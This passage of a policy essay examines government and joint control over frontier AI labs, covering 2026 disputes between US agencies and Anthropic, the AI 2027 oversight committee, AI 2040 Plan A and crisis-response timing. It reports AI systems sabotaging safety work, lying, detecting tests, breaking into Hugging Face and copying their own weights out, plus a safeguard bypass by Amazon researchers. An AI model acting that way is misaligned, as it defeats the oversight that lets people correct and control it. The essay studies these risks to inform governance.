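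A lab can make some decisions more like a ceremony by settling the criteria before a crisis. For example, the holders could agree to restart a model only if it passes certain tests. They would then have to check the results but not argue about what the results should be. This approach depends on how reliable the tests are. If a model can tell that it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra often seemed to, the holders still have to judge whether to trust a good result.

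## Government orders to a lab

A government can try to overrule everyone who holds the controls inside a lab, from the chief executive to the key holders. The US government tried this twice with Anthropic in 2026. In the spring, the Defense Department punished the company for refusing to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. In June, Anthropic took its two newest models offline in response to a Commerce Department order.

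### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

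The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The order was about foreigners, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American hospitals and banks.

Daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and government agencies use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June, after 18 days, he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

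### A private letter that works like a law

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. The department usually does this by publishing a rule, but it can also privately send one company what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, saying that certain exports now need a licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The order to Anthropic was the first such letter to cover every foreigner in the world. It applied even inside Anthropic's offices because US law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

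Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One provision allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Another requires a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), also by a law firm, finds three reasons to doubt that these provisions were enough:

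- Until then the department had never counted a whole AI model as technology it could control, as distinct from the model's weights or code.
- Customers of a hosted model never receive its weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power.
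- The rule on military intelligence applies to specific countries, but the order applied to citizens of all of them.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. That basis would have supported a narrower order better than the one Lutnick sent.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had consulted other agencies and the public as required, who would decide when the models could return, and by what criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

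### How dangerous was Fable 5?

Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Amazon and other companies warned the government, according to Semafor. Officials were also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

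Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood the report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model the company tested could also write the same demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Before the release, Anthropic had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with outside bodies, including the US government.

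Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which was losing money while the models were offline. But Anthropic named the models it had tested, so Amazon or the government could repeat the comparison. It also reported that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

The government's best argument is that nobody could be sure of this on the Friday evening. A bypass that exposes a few simple flaws might have been the first sign of one that unlocks everything, which Anthropic itself expects someone to find eventually. A weekend's pause for testing would have been easy to defend, but eighteen days are harder to justify because the stop also took the model away from people defending computer systems, including allies abroad. Until 26 June the order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, which may have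 made the safeguards harder to repair.

### The supply-chain dispute

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without human control. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but refused to lift these two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance laws were not written with AI's capabilities in mind.

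On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that he threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company.

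Congress created the supply-chain label to keep saboteurs out of sensitive government systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the department's case for applying it to Anthropic, argued that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later said this referred to a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders told the department to phone them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. A commander under missile attack would have good reason to object to having to make such a call.

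The sabotage argument failed in court. Anthropic hands each model over to the department or a contractor, who test it before use. After the handover, the company cannot change the model, switch it off or see what the military asks it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and argued instead that a future model might contain hidden faults. Judge Rita Lin replied that the department could test future models too, and that it decided for itself when to install them.

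Lin blocked the bans on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public statements, denied it a chance to respond and gone beyond what the statute allowed. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage. Her ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), observers expected the government to appeal.

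Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could review that designation. The court upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the statute does not require bad intent, so a supplier's actions can make it a risk whatever its reasons. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) describes the dissent by Judge Karen Henderson, who warned that any contractor willing to enforce terms the department found unreasonable would now count as a risk. CCIA, which represents technology companies, shares her concern.

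One designation is therefore unlawful while the other stands, and MeriTalk reported that the remaining designation keeps defence contractors from using Anthropic's models on military contracts. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, report that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October and that the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

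### Orders take hours and courts take weeks

The two disputes show how far an order can get before a judge rules on it.

| Dispute | Event | Time since the government acted |
|---|---|---|
| June export controls | Anthropic's deadline to comply | About 90 minutes |
| | Approved institutions regain Mythos 5 | 14 days |
| | The government withdraws the order | 18 days |
| Supply-chain bans of 27 February | Anthropic sues | 10 days |
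| | Judge Lin blocks the bans | 27 days |
| | The appeals court refuses to suspend the second designation | 40 days |
| | Lin's final judgment | 181 days |
| | The appeals court upholds the second designation | 210 days |

Judge Lin issued her first order 17 days after the lawsuit was filed. If Anthropic had sued over the export controls on 13 June, a ruling at the same pace would have come on 30 June, the day Lutnick withdrew the controls. Courts can issue a temporary order within a day in an extreme case, but judges are most reluctant to interfere when the government says lives are at stake. In April the appeals court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer lasting harm, yet let the designation stand because it did not want to manage the military's AI suppliers "during an active military conflict".

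Much of the damage happens before a court rules. Several agencies cut off Claude within hours of Trump's announcement in February, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about doing business with it. A court can order an agency to lift a ban, and a lab can switch its model back on. But if officials had demanded a copy of the weights instead, a ruling 27 days later might have come too late, because nobody could be sure of recovering every copy.

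### What other powers the government has

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have tested a different power. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that a president could put military orders ahead of a company's other business. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. Officials can also use the act to demand information. In 2023, Biden issued an executive order that used it to make labs report very large training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

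The act could probably give the Pentagon priority in buying a model that a lab already sells, but it is less clear that it could remove the lab's conditions. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, or who wants something it does not supply. Anthropic could argue that its two restrictions were regular terms. The government could answer that this exception was meant to protect a supplier's price and payment terms, not to give it a say in how an army fights. An order to retrain Claude without its guardrails would be harder to defend, since Anthropic could say that it does not sell such a model. Hegseth chose the supply-chain label instead, so the courts did not have to decide these questions.

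Lin pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because the Defense Production Act would have treated Claude as essential to national security while the supply-chain statute treated it as a danger.

The president cannot seize a lab without authority from Congress or the Constitution. In April 1952 President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled within eight weeks that he needed such authority and lacked it. If Congress did authorise a seizure, the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners fair compensation. For Anthropic, which expected to be worth about $1.5 trillion when it filed to sell shares, the compensation would exceed a normal year's US military budget.

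| Legal tool | What it lets officials do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Restrict foreigners' access to a model | Doubtful authority over remote use, and none over use by Americans |
| Supply-chain rules | Keep a lab out of sensitive government systems | The model stays available to everyone else |
| Defense Production Act | Put government orders first and demand information | Uncertain power to remove a lab's conditions or guardrails |
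| Nationalisation | Take over all six controls | Needs an act of Congress and a huge payment |

### Stopping, using and altering a model

The June order shows that officials can stop a public model quickly, but a ban on foreign users would do little against a model that was dangerous no matter who used it. Anthropic's American employees could lawfully have kept using Fable 5 inside the company. A month later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Even if officials had learned of that test in time, a ban on foreign users would not have stopped it. None of the powers in the table clearly covers an American company's use of its own model on its own computers.

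Officials already have considerable power over how Claude is used, because the military runs copies that Anthropic cannot reach. The two restrictions were promises in a contract, and Anthropic might never have found out if the department had broken them. The company's main leverage was its choice of whether to supply the next model. It had no technical means of blocking military operations, though Hegseth accused it of trying to seize "veto power" over them.

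The power to compel changes is the least tested, though the government got a change in June without ordering one. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique Amazon had found over 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to future models and to share its findings about misuse. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if the company broke its commitments but, as Spencer Fane points out, he set no criteria for doing so and offered no right to a hearing or an appeal.

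An official who can keep a model switched off can therefore bargain over how the lab changes it. In June, this led to a stricter filter. The same pressure could make a lab remove guardrails for one favoured agency, and the public might never hear of it because the letters are private.

### The June executive order and the Super Intelligence Force

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for working with AI companies. According to Spencer Fane, the system provides for up to 30 days of government access to a frontier model before its release. Security officials had until August to devise secret tests for deciding which models the system covers. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or advance approval requirement for AI models.

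Lutnick's letter made it hard to regard the system as voluntary. On 26 June, at officials' request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step. Officials did not need to issue an order, and OpenAI had good reason to agree, having just seen its rival Anthropic lose its best product for two weeks.

Early access could still improve on what happened in June. If officials had found the bypass during a 30-day trial, Anthropic could have fixed it before customers depended on the model. But government testers already had a chance to find it when they examined Fable 5's safeguards before release.

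On 4 October Trump announced a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. Such a task force can bring together intelligence, technical advice and the powers of several departments. That might have helped in the spring, when the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a threat while other agencies were preparing to use its Mythos model. But a task force cannot give officials legal powers that Congress has not granted. With an intelligence chief in charge, the reasons for an order are also more likely to stay secret.

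### Should the government take over a lab?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for government control in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a private company could not protect the weights of a superhuman model from Chinese spies, and that such a model would be too important militarily to leave to a chief executive. Governments at least have courts, elections and a chain of command tested over centuries. He expected an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with a large defence contractor than to an outright purchase of the lab. Whether officials should have the last word is a separate question from how a government-run project or a body shared with companies might work.

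Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the narrower argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. He agrees with Lin that invoking national security should not exempt the government from judicial review, and accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business.

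Tom Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought worry that merging labs under a government would leave fewer independent projects able to notice or resist a seizure of power. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It objected that the June order did not follow such a process, and that applying the order's standard across the industry would halt almost every new model.

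Legitimacy is the strongest argument for giving the government control. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and decisions about war belong with people who answer to the public. That justifies giving elected officials the last word under a law, but not every order a minister sends by letter. Congress had not clearly given Lutnick power over remote use of a model, and its members had to rely partly on press reports to find out what he had done.

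The government's record on expertise is worse. In March the Pentagon justified its designation partly by arguing that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the company had no means of doing so. In June officials halted a product because of a technique that, according to Anthropic's evidence, gave attackers nothing they could not get from older models. The government does know things that labs do not, such as which foreign services are trying to steal a model. If it took over a lab, it would also gain the lab's experts, if they stayed. OpenAI's board learned in 2023 that its legal authority meant little once the staff threatened to leave, and a government cannot force researchers to keep working. Automating the researchers' work would make their ability to quit a weaker check on officials, as it would on a chief executive.

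A government may be quicker to switch a model off than to restore it. Lutnick's letter took effect faster than most boards could have met, but only after another company had raised the alarm, three days after release. Officials outside a lab will usually learn of a danger later than its engineers do. They can also be slow to restore a model, partly because they are more likely to be blamed for an attack if they switch it back on than if they keep it off. Some caution about restarting is sensible, but it becomes paralysis if defenders need the model and nobody has decided what conditions it must meet to return.

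The best reason not to nationalise a lab is that the people in office might misuse it. A federal judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, within three days of the company's refusal to agree to unrestricted military use. The appeals court upheld a designation under a different statute, but its decision offers little reassurance about misuse, because it doesn't require officials to show that the company meant any harm. Anthropic could fight back because it was a separate company with its own lawyers, money and public voice. If the government had owned the lab, Hegseth could have ordered the restrictions removed, and there would have been no contract to dispute and perhaps nobody with standing to sue.

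Aschenbrenner could reply that a chief executive with the same model might be just as dangerous and would face no election. That is a good argument for letting officials stop a lab, but a much weaker one for letting them run its model, because that would transfer the chief executive's power to a president who already commands the army.

A law could treat orders to stop a model differently from orders to use it. Officials could stop any frontier model at once, including one that a lab uses only internally, if they gave the company their evidence within a day or two. The stop would end after perhaps two weeks unless a judge extended it. Officials would need a judge's approval before using a model against the lab's conditions or having its guardrails removed. In a real emergency, this might delay them by a few hours. A hostile administration could still abuse the law by ordering repeated short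 stops, and judges would need technical advisers who worked for neither side. But under such a law, Lutnick would have had to defend his order in court by 26 June, and Hegseth would have had to persuade a judge before he could compel Anthropic to drop its restrictions.

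## Joint committees and government-run projects

In 2026, the US government gave Anthropic orders from outside the company. It could instead take seats on the body that controls a lab's model, or run the model itself. It has done neither with a frontier lab, so the evidence on both options comes from scenarios, written proposals and a wartime agreement about the atomic bomb.

### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

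Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe a joint committee in *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. The story follows OpenBrain, the fictional company that also appears in Kastner's account of a chief executive's takeover. By autumn 2027, OpenBrain's strongest model, Agent-4, does most of the company's research. Safety staff find signs that it is secretly sabotaging their work, and someone leaks their memo about it to the press.

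In the AI 2027 scenario, Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House responds by amending an existing contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off when employees protest.

A contract can quickly create a joint committee because Congress doesn't have to pass a law. But the parties can rewrite the contract, and it gives Congress and the courts no part in the committee's decisions.

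The committee first has to decide whether OpenBrain should stop using Agent-4 internally. Worried researchers argue that the whole project now depends on a model that may be working against it. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes extra training and monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. In the scenario's other ending, OpenBrain races on and AI wipes out humanity.

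A month later the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders cooperate in return for a place in the merged project. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president.

### Protecting the members from each other

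Some members of the enlarged committee fantasise about taking over the world. Anyone who could secretly make the models loyal to himself might manage it, so the committee adopts three protections:

- The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out how the models should behave.
- The Spec tells the models not to help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future models.
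- Every member, with their staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of all use of the models inside the project.

A note to *AI 2027* adds that the committee's orders outrank those of any individual leader. A chief executive or president could therefore no longer tell the models to make their successors loyal to him. The models are also easier to check for hidden loyalties than Agent-4 was, because they reason in readable English.

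These rules protect members from each other much more than they protect outsiders from the committee. Outsiders cannot read the logs, and the members could agree to change the Spec in their own favour. Because changes need unanimous approval, any one of up to 20 members can also block a badly needed correction to the models. The logs offer little protection if every member relies on copies of the same model to read them.

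The committee could sway the 2028 presidential election because it decides which candidates may use OpenBrain's newest model, potentially the best campaign adviser in the world. Its members give both major parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because one of them might expose any favoritism. The opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI, and the vice-president replies that Congress would be too slow.

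Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not think this arrangement can last. The public would eventually realise how powerful the committee was, and its members would have to give up their power or use the AI to subvert democracy. If the members were divided, some might go to Congress, which could act because neither side would have all the AI systems. But a united committee, or a majority that had purged its opponents, could probably keep power indefinitely.

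The scenario is a forecast, not an endorsement of many of the choices in it. The better ending is described as depending partly on "virtuous people winning power struggles". The scenario can't show how likely a real committee would be to behave well, but it identifies a weakness in the design: every safeguard depends on the members continuing to disagree.

### How *AI 2040* would spread control

The main recommendation of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is Plan A, a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until about 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would also make labs more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries.

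Plan A has no equivalent of the Oversight Committee. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that each country would regulate its own companies while the other checked what they were doing. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and put almost all existing ones in data centres that both could inspect. They would also agree on a ceiling on model capabilities and raise it together.

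Under the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, companies would still own and run the data centres where they train models, and American and Chinese auditors would make sure that each company logged its work. Nearly all the research would be public, and anyone could buy computing time in the data centres to run experiments on the latest models. The weights would stay inside, and a limit of about one megabyte a second on all outgoing data would make them very slow to steal. Copying a ten-terabyte model would take almost four months, even if a thief had the whole connection.

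Publishing the research is partly a check on power. Officials who regulate a secretive lab have to rely on technical advice from its employees, who have an interest in what the regulators decide. Under Plan A, rival companies, academics and courts could examine the same evidence, but secret projects could also copy the methods. Plan A roughly estimates that about 67% of algorithmic advances would leak, compared with 47% if only auditors and on-site researchers saw the work. It accepts this because it treats bad regulation as a greater concern than secret projects.

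Plan A also gives each government a way to stop the other's models without being able to use them. One option is a kill switch held by the rival. Another is to build new data centres where the rival could easily seize them. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes a passage in which China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own machines rather than let the other capture them.

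This plan separates the power to use AI from the power to stop it more clearly than most, but it is drastic, because a false alarm could destroy machines that hospitals and businesses rely on. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building so many data centres is wise only if inspections and the destruction of the machines both work reliably, and if secret projects are a serious concern. Otherwise, a collapse of the deal would restart the race with far more computing power.

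The plan also spreads control unevenly. Other countries would be observers with hardly any vote, according to *Introducing Plan A* by Alexander (2026), who helped write *AI 2027* and contributed some text to its successor. Once researchers were certain that AI was fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, governments would give it the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continued to run everyday policy. *Introducing Plan A* puts the chance that something like the plan happens at only 5–20% and predicts that the leading AI companies will oppose it.

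### A single national project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what the US government should do if it brings all AGI work into one project under its direct control. The paper takes no position on whether the government should do this, but warns that a careless project could harm national security more than leaving the work to private companies.

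The design begins with the technical staff, who will usually see a danger first. They would report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model had grown by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of warning signs. Urgent reports could use a channel like CRITIC, an American system for intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

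These reports would go to the project's leadership (a board and selected officials from the executive branch), an internal audit team, and a risk team. The risk team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint and would be separate from the people who manage the risks. This separation is useful because engineers who have spent months on a safeguard may be reluctant to admit that it doesn't work.

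Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. The board would also approve red lines, fixed limits on the authority AI systems could have when carrying out research. Developers would have to show that a model was safe before moving to the next stage. Between stages, either the technical staff or the leadership could call an emergency pause.

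A staff member who disagreed could use a formal dissent channel and remain anonymous by having a representative speak for them. The channel would have to resolve the complaint, not just record it. Before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, an OpenAI employee who wanted the test stopped could have used such a channel to force someone senior to answer.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a geopolitics division to prepare for crises, including the theft of a model's weights and an attempt by insiders to seize power. Preparing for a power grab is sensible, but the plan has to work even when the suspect is in charge. If the division answers only to officials the president can dismiss, it may be unable to act against the president. Congress could require the risk team to alert both parties' leaders and a court. It could also give board members long fixed terms like those at the Federal Reserve,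 if the courts accepted limits on the president's power to dismiss them.

### Allies and investors as owners

An allied project would give foreign governments a stake in the models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. The largest training runs would take place at a few heavily protected sites.

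Countries and companies would join largely to get advanced chips. Belfield also wants an international agency to check each country's regulation, and a treaty denying such chips to countries without approved rules. He argues that a joint project could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a large technology company or a single state. That is plausible if the allies can refuse a dangerous use, but if they only contribute money and receive access, the host government has much the same power as it would over a national project.

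The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to leave AGI development to companies. Under his open global investment model, people, pension funds and governments everywhere could buy shares in those companies, and the host government would regulate them. An important project would then need the consent of both the company and the government, whereas a state-run project would need only the government's. The model also requires little public money and gives existing investors less reason to resist.

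Owning shares in an AI company doesn't necessarily bring control over its models. Anthropic's public shareholders, for example, cannot outvote its founders. Wide ownership would spread the profits from AI more reliably than it would spread authority over a model. Critics also object that wide ownership would reward founders and early investors who, in their view, made the world less safe. Governments could tax very large gains, but a tax would not give the public a vote on how a company used its model.

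### The same questions for each design

Some of the answers below depend on a law or treaty that nobody has written, and the word "probably" marks the likeliest outcome.

| Design | Who appoints the members? | Who can stop the model? | Who can use it? | What happens in a deadlock? | Who can dissolve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* committee | The company and the White House | A majority of the committee | Project leaders, with logs open to all members | Probably nothing changes, so the model keeps running | The government and the company, by changing the contract |
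| *AI 2040* deal | Each government chooses its own regulators and auditors | The company or its government; the rival can force the loss of new computers | Companies and their customers | The capability ceiling stays where it is | Either government, at the cost of its new data centres |
| National project | Probably the president, under a law | Technical staff, leaders or the board | Project staff, within the board's limits | Probably no new training or wider permissions | Congress |
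| Allied partnership | Probably the member governments and companies | Probably the managers or the host government | Members, on agreed terms | Probably the host government prevails | The members, though the host would keep the computers |
| Open global investment | Shareholders elect the directors | The company or the host government | The company and its customers, within the law | Projects that need both sides' consent do not begin | Shareholders, or a government that takes the company over |

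The national project concentrates power most, because one president would probably choose the board and also command the soldiers and spies who most wanted to use the model. Under the *AI 2040* deal, it would take two governments to change the ceiling, and the change would apply to everybody.

### A five–five split

Suppose a joint committee has five members from the company and five from the government. Safety staff report that the model may be sabotaging their work. The government members want to stop the model, the company members want to keep it running with more monitoring, and nobody will change sides. The result then depends on the committee's rule for ties.

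| Rule | Result of a 5–5 vote |
|---|---|
| Stopping needs a majority | The model keeps running |
| Continuing needs a majority | The model stops |
| The chair breaks ties | Whoever chose the chair probably wins |
| Any three members can stop it, and restarting needs three from each side | The model stops until some members on both sides agree to restart it |

Most committees would treat a tied motion as failed, so a suspect model would keep running if the executives voted together against stopping it. The delay could be harmful, since copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times faster than people. If the members argued from Friday evening until Monday morning, each copy would have the equivalent of about four months to think.

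The national project would do better at a checkpoint, because the developers need the board's approval to continue and a tied vote would stop them. If the danger appeared between checkpoints, the model would keep running unless the staff or the leadership called a pause.

The rule that lets any three members stop the model is safer, but it allows either side to demand concessions before restarting it. For example, the officials could refuse to restart it until the company agreed to remove guardrails for the army. The committee can reduce this risk by letting an independent panel decide whether the model has met restart conditions agreed in advance. Essential work, such as defending hospitals' networks, would also need a simple replacement for the model while it is stopped.

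A partial stop might also win over a sixth committee member. In *AI 2027*, after the committee votes, OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running but cuts the link that lets its half a million copies share their memory, so they have to message each other in English. Researchers then question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies, which persuades the leaders to shut the model down. A real model might use the extra time to escape, so this compromise makes sense only if the staff can contain the model.

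Now suppose the officials want to use a guardrail-free model to attack a foreign network and the executives refuse. The ordinary rule for ties works well here, because a tied vote means nobody uses the model. Ties should therefore favour the option in which the model does less, unless a sudden stop would endanger people.

### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

The United States and Britain once shared a veto over the use of the atomic bomb. On 19 August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which brought Britain's atomic research into the American project. They promised that neither country would use the bomb against the other, and that each would get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing information with a third country. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian supervised the cooperation.

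The United States asked for Britain's consent to use the bomb against Japan, and Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson reported that Britain agreed at a meeting of the committee on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test and about a month before Hiroshima. Churchill had no wish to object, so the episode shows that the two governments followed the procedure, but not that a British refusal would have stopped the attack. The Americans held the bombs and the aircraft, and Britain had no physical means of enforcing its veto.

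The promise did not last long after the war. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut off most sharing of atomic information, even with Britain. Roosevelt and Churchill had kept their agreement secret, and the Senate had never approved it. When leading members of Congress learned in 1947 that a foreign government had a veto over American weapons, they wanted it removed. Britain gave up the veto in January 1948, less than four and a half years after the signing, in a deal that offered some technical cooperation and gave the United States more of the available uranium.

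Britain lost its veto when the United States no longer needed its help enough to keep the promise. An allied AI partnership could fail in the same way, even if its members were sincere when they signed. Allies would have more leverage if they continued to supply something the project could not replace. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies each, some of them outside the United States. Withholding new chips would slow future projects, but it wouldn't stop a model already running on American computers. To stop that model, the allies would need to hold keys, and legislatures would have to approve the arrangement openly.

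Kokotajlo argues that the comparison is also limited because a president could hardly use nuclear weapons to become dictator of the United States, whereas superintelligence would help in political struggles at home as well as in war. An ally's veto over military use would therefore leave much of the danger in place. The ally would also need to know about surveillance, political advice and changes to the model, which most governments would be reluctant to show another country.

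### One project or several

The best argument for merging the labs is that competition makes them reluctant to stop. In *AI 2027*, the executives object to a pause mainly because a Chinese company is two months behind. The merger raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, while its Chinese rival has about 10%. OpenBrain can then use a more transparent model without losing its lead, even though that model speeds up research by a factor of 20 instead of 70. One project would also need fewer inspectors, and a government could protect the project's weights with resources that no company has.

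A national merger ends only the domestic race. After the merger in *AI 2027*, the president still tries to beat China instead of making a deal, and safety staff who beg for more time don't get it. A project that had absorbed every domestic rival might race even harder, because officials would see any delay as a national defeat.

A single project makes oversight easier because inspectors have only one set of buildings to visit, but harder because nearly everyone who understands the latest models works for the project. When there are several labs, a competitor has the knowledge and motive to expose a reckless decision. Staff who resign in protest can continue their work elsewhere, and a faction that captures one lab still faces others with similar models. A single project removes these checks at a time when AI may make a coup easier.

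Rival labs are a poor safeguard if the leader is far ahead, as Kastner's OpenBrain was, or if all the labs are cutting corners to keep up. They also give thieves more targets. The case for a merger is therefore strongest if several labs are close to building something they cannot control and no shared limit is possible.

Governments could give a joint body the power to stop every lab at once but not to use any lab's model. A lab that paused under such an order would not lose ground to domestic competitors, though it could still lose ground to foreign rivals without a deal like the one in *AI 2040*. No committee would control the only powerful model. The joint body could still abuse its power by stopping some labs and sparing a favourite, so any stop order should cover every lab with a comparable model and expire automatically unless the members renew it.

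## Deciding in time

Whoever holds the controls has to be able to act in time. Even a joint body that can stop every lab is useless if the harm comes before its members meet. Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition of control requires somebody to be able to act "while intervention can still alter the outcome".

### Adding up the hours

A response to a crisis has five stages: detecting a sign of trouble, understanding what it means, convening the holders, deciding, and carrying out the decision. If H is the time from the start of the trouble to serious harm, the holders have control only if

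detect + understand + convene + decide + carry out < H

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has begun to copy its own weights to an outside computer and will finish in six hours.

| Stage | A committee decides | The engineer on duty decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Understand | 3 hours | 20 minutes |
| Convene | 2 hours | None |
| Decide | 1 hour | 5 minutes |
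| Carry out | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Total | 6 hours 45 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |

The committee is 45 minutes late. Halving its debate would save only half an hour, but understanding the problem in two hours instead of three would let it finish in time. The engineer finishes with almost five hours to spare, partly because a strong suspicion is enough to justify a stop that the lab can reverse.

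In a real crisis, nobody knows when harm will occur. If it is equally likely to occur at any moment and takes a day on average, the chance that it occurs during a response lasting T hours is 1 − e^(−T/24). This is about 25% for the committee and 5% for the engineer. If a faster model cut the average to six hours, the chances would rise to 68% and 18%. A procedure quick enough for this year's model may therefore be too slow for the next one.

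### How OpenAI lost seven weeks

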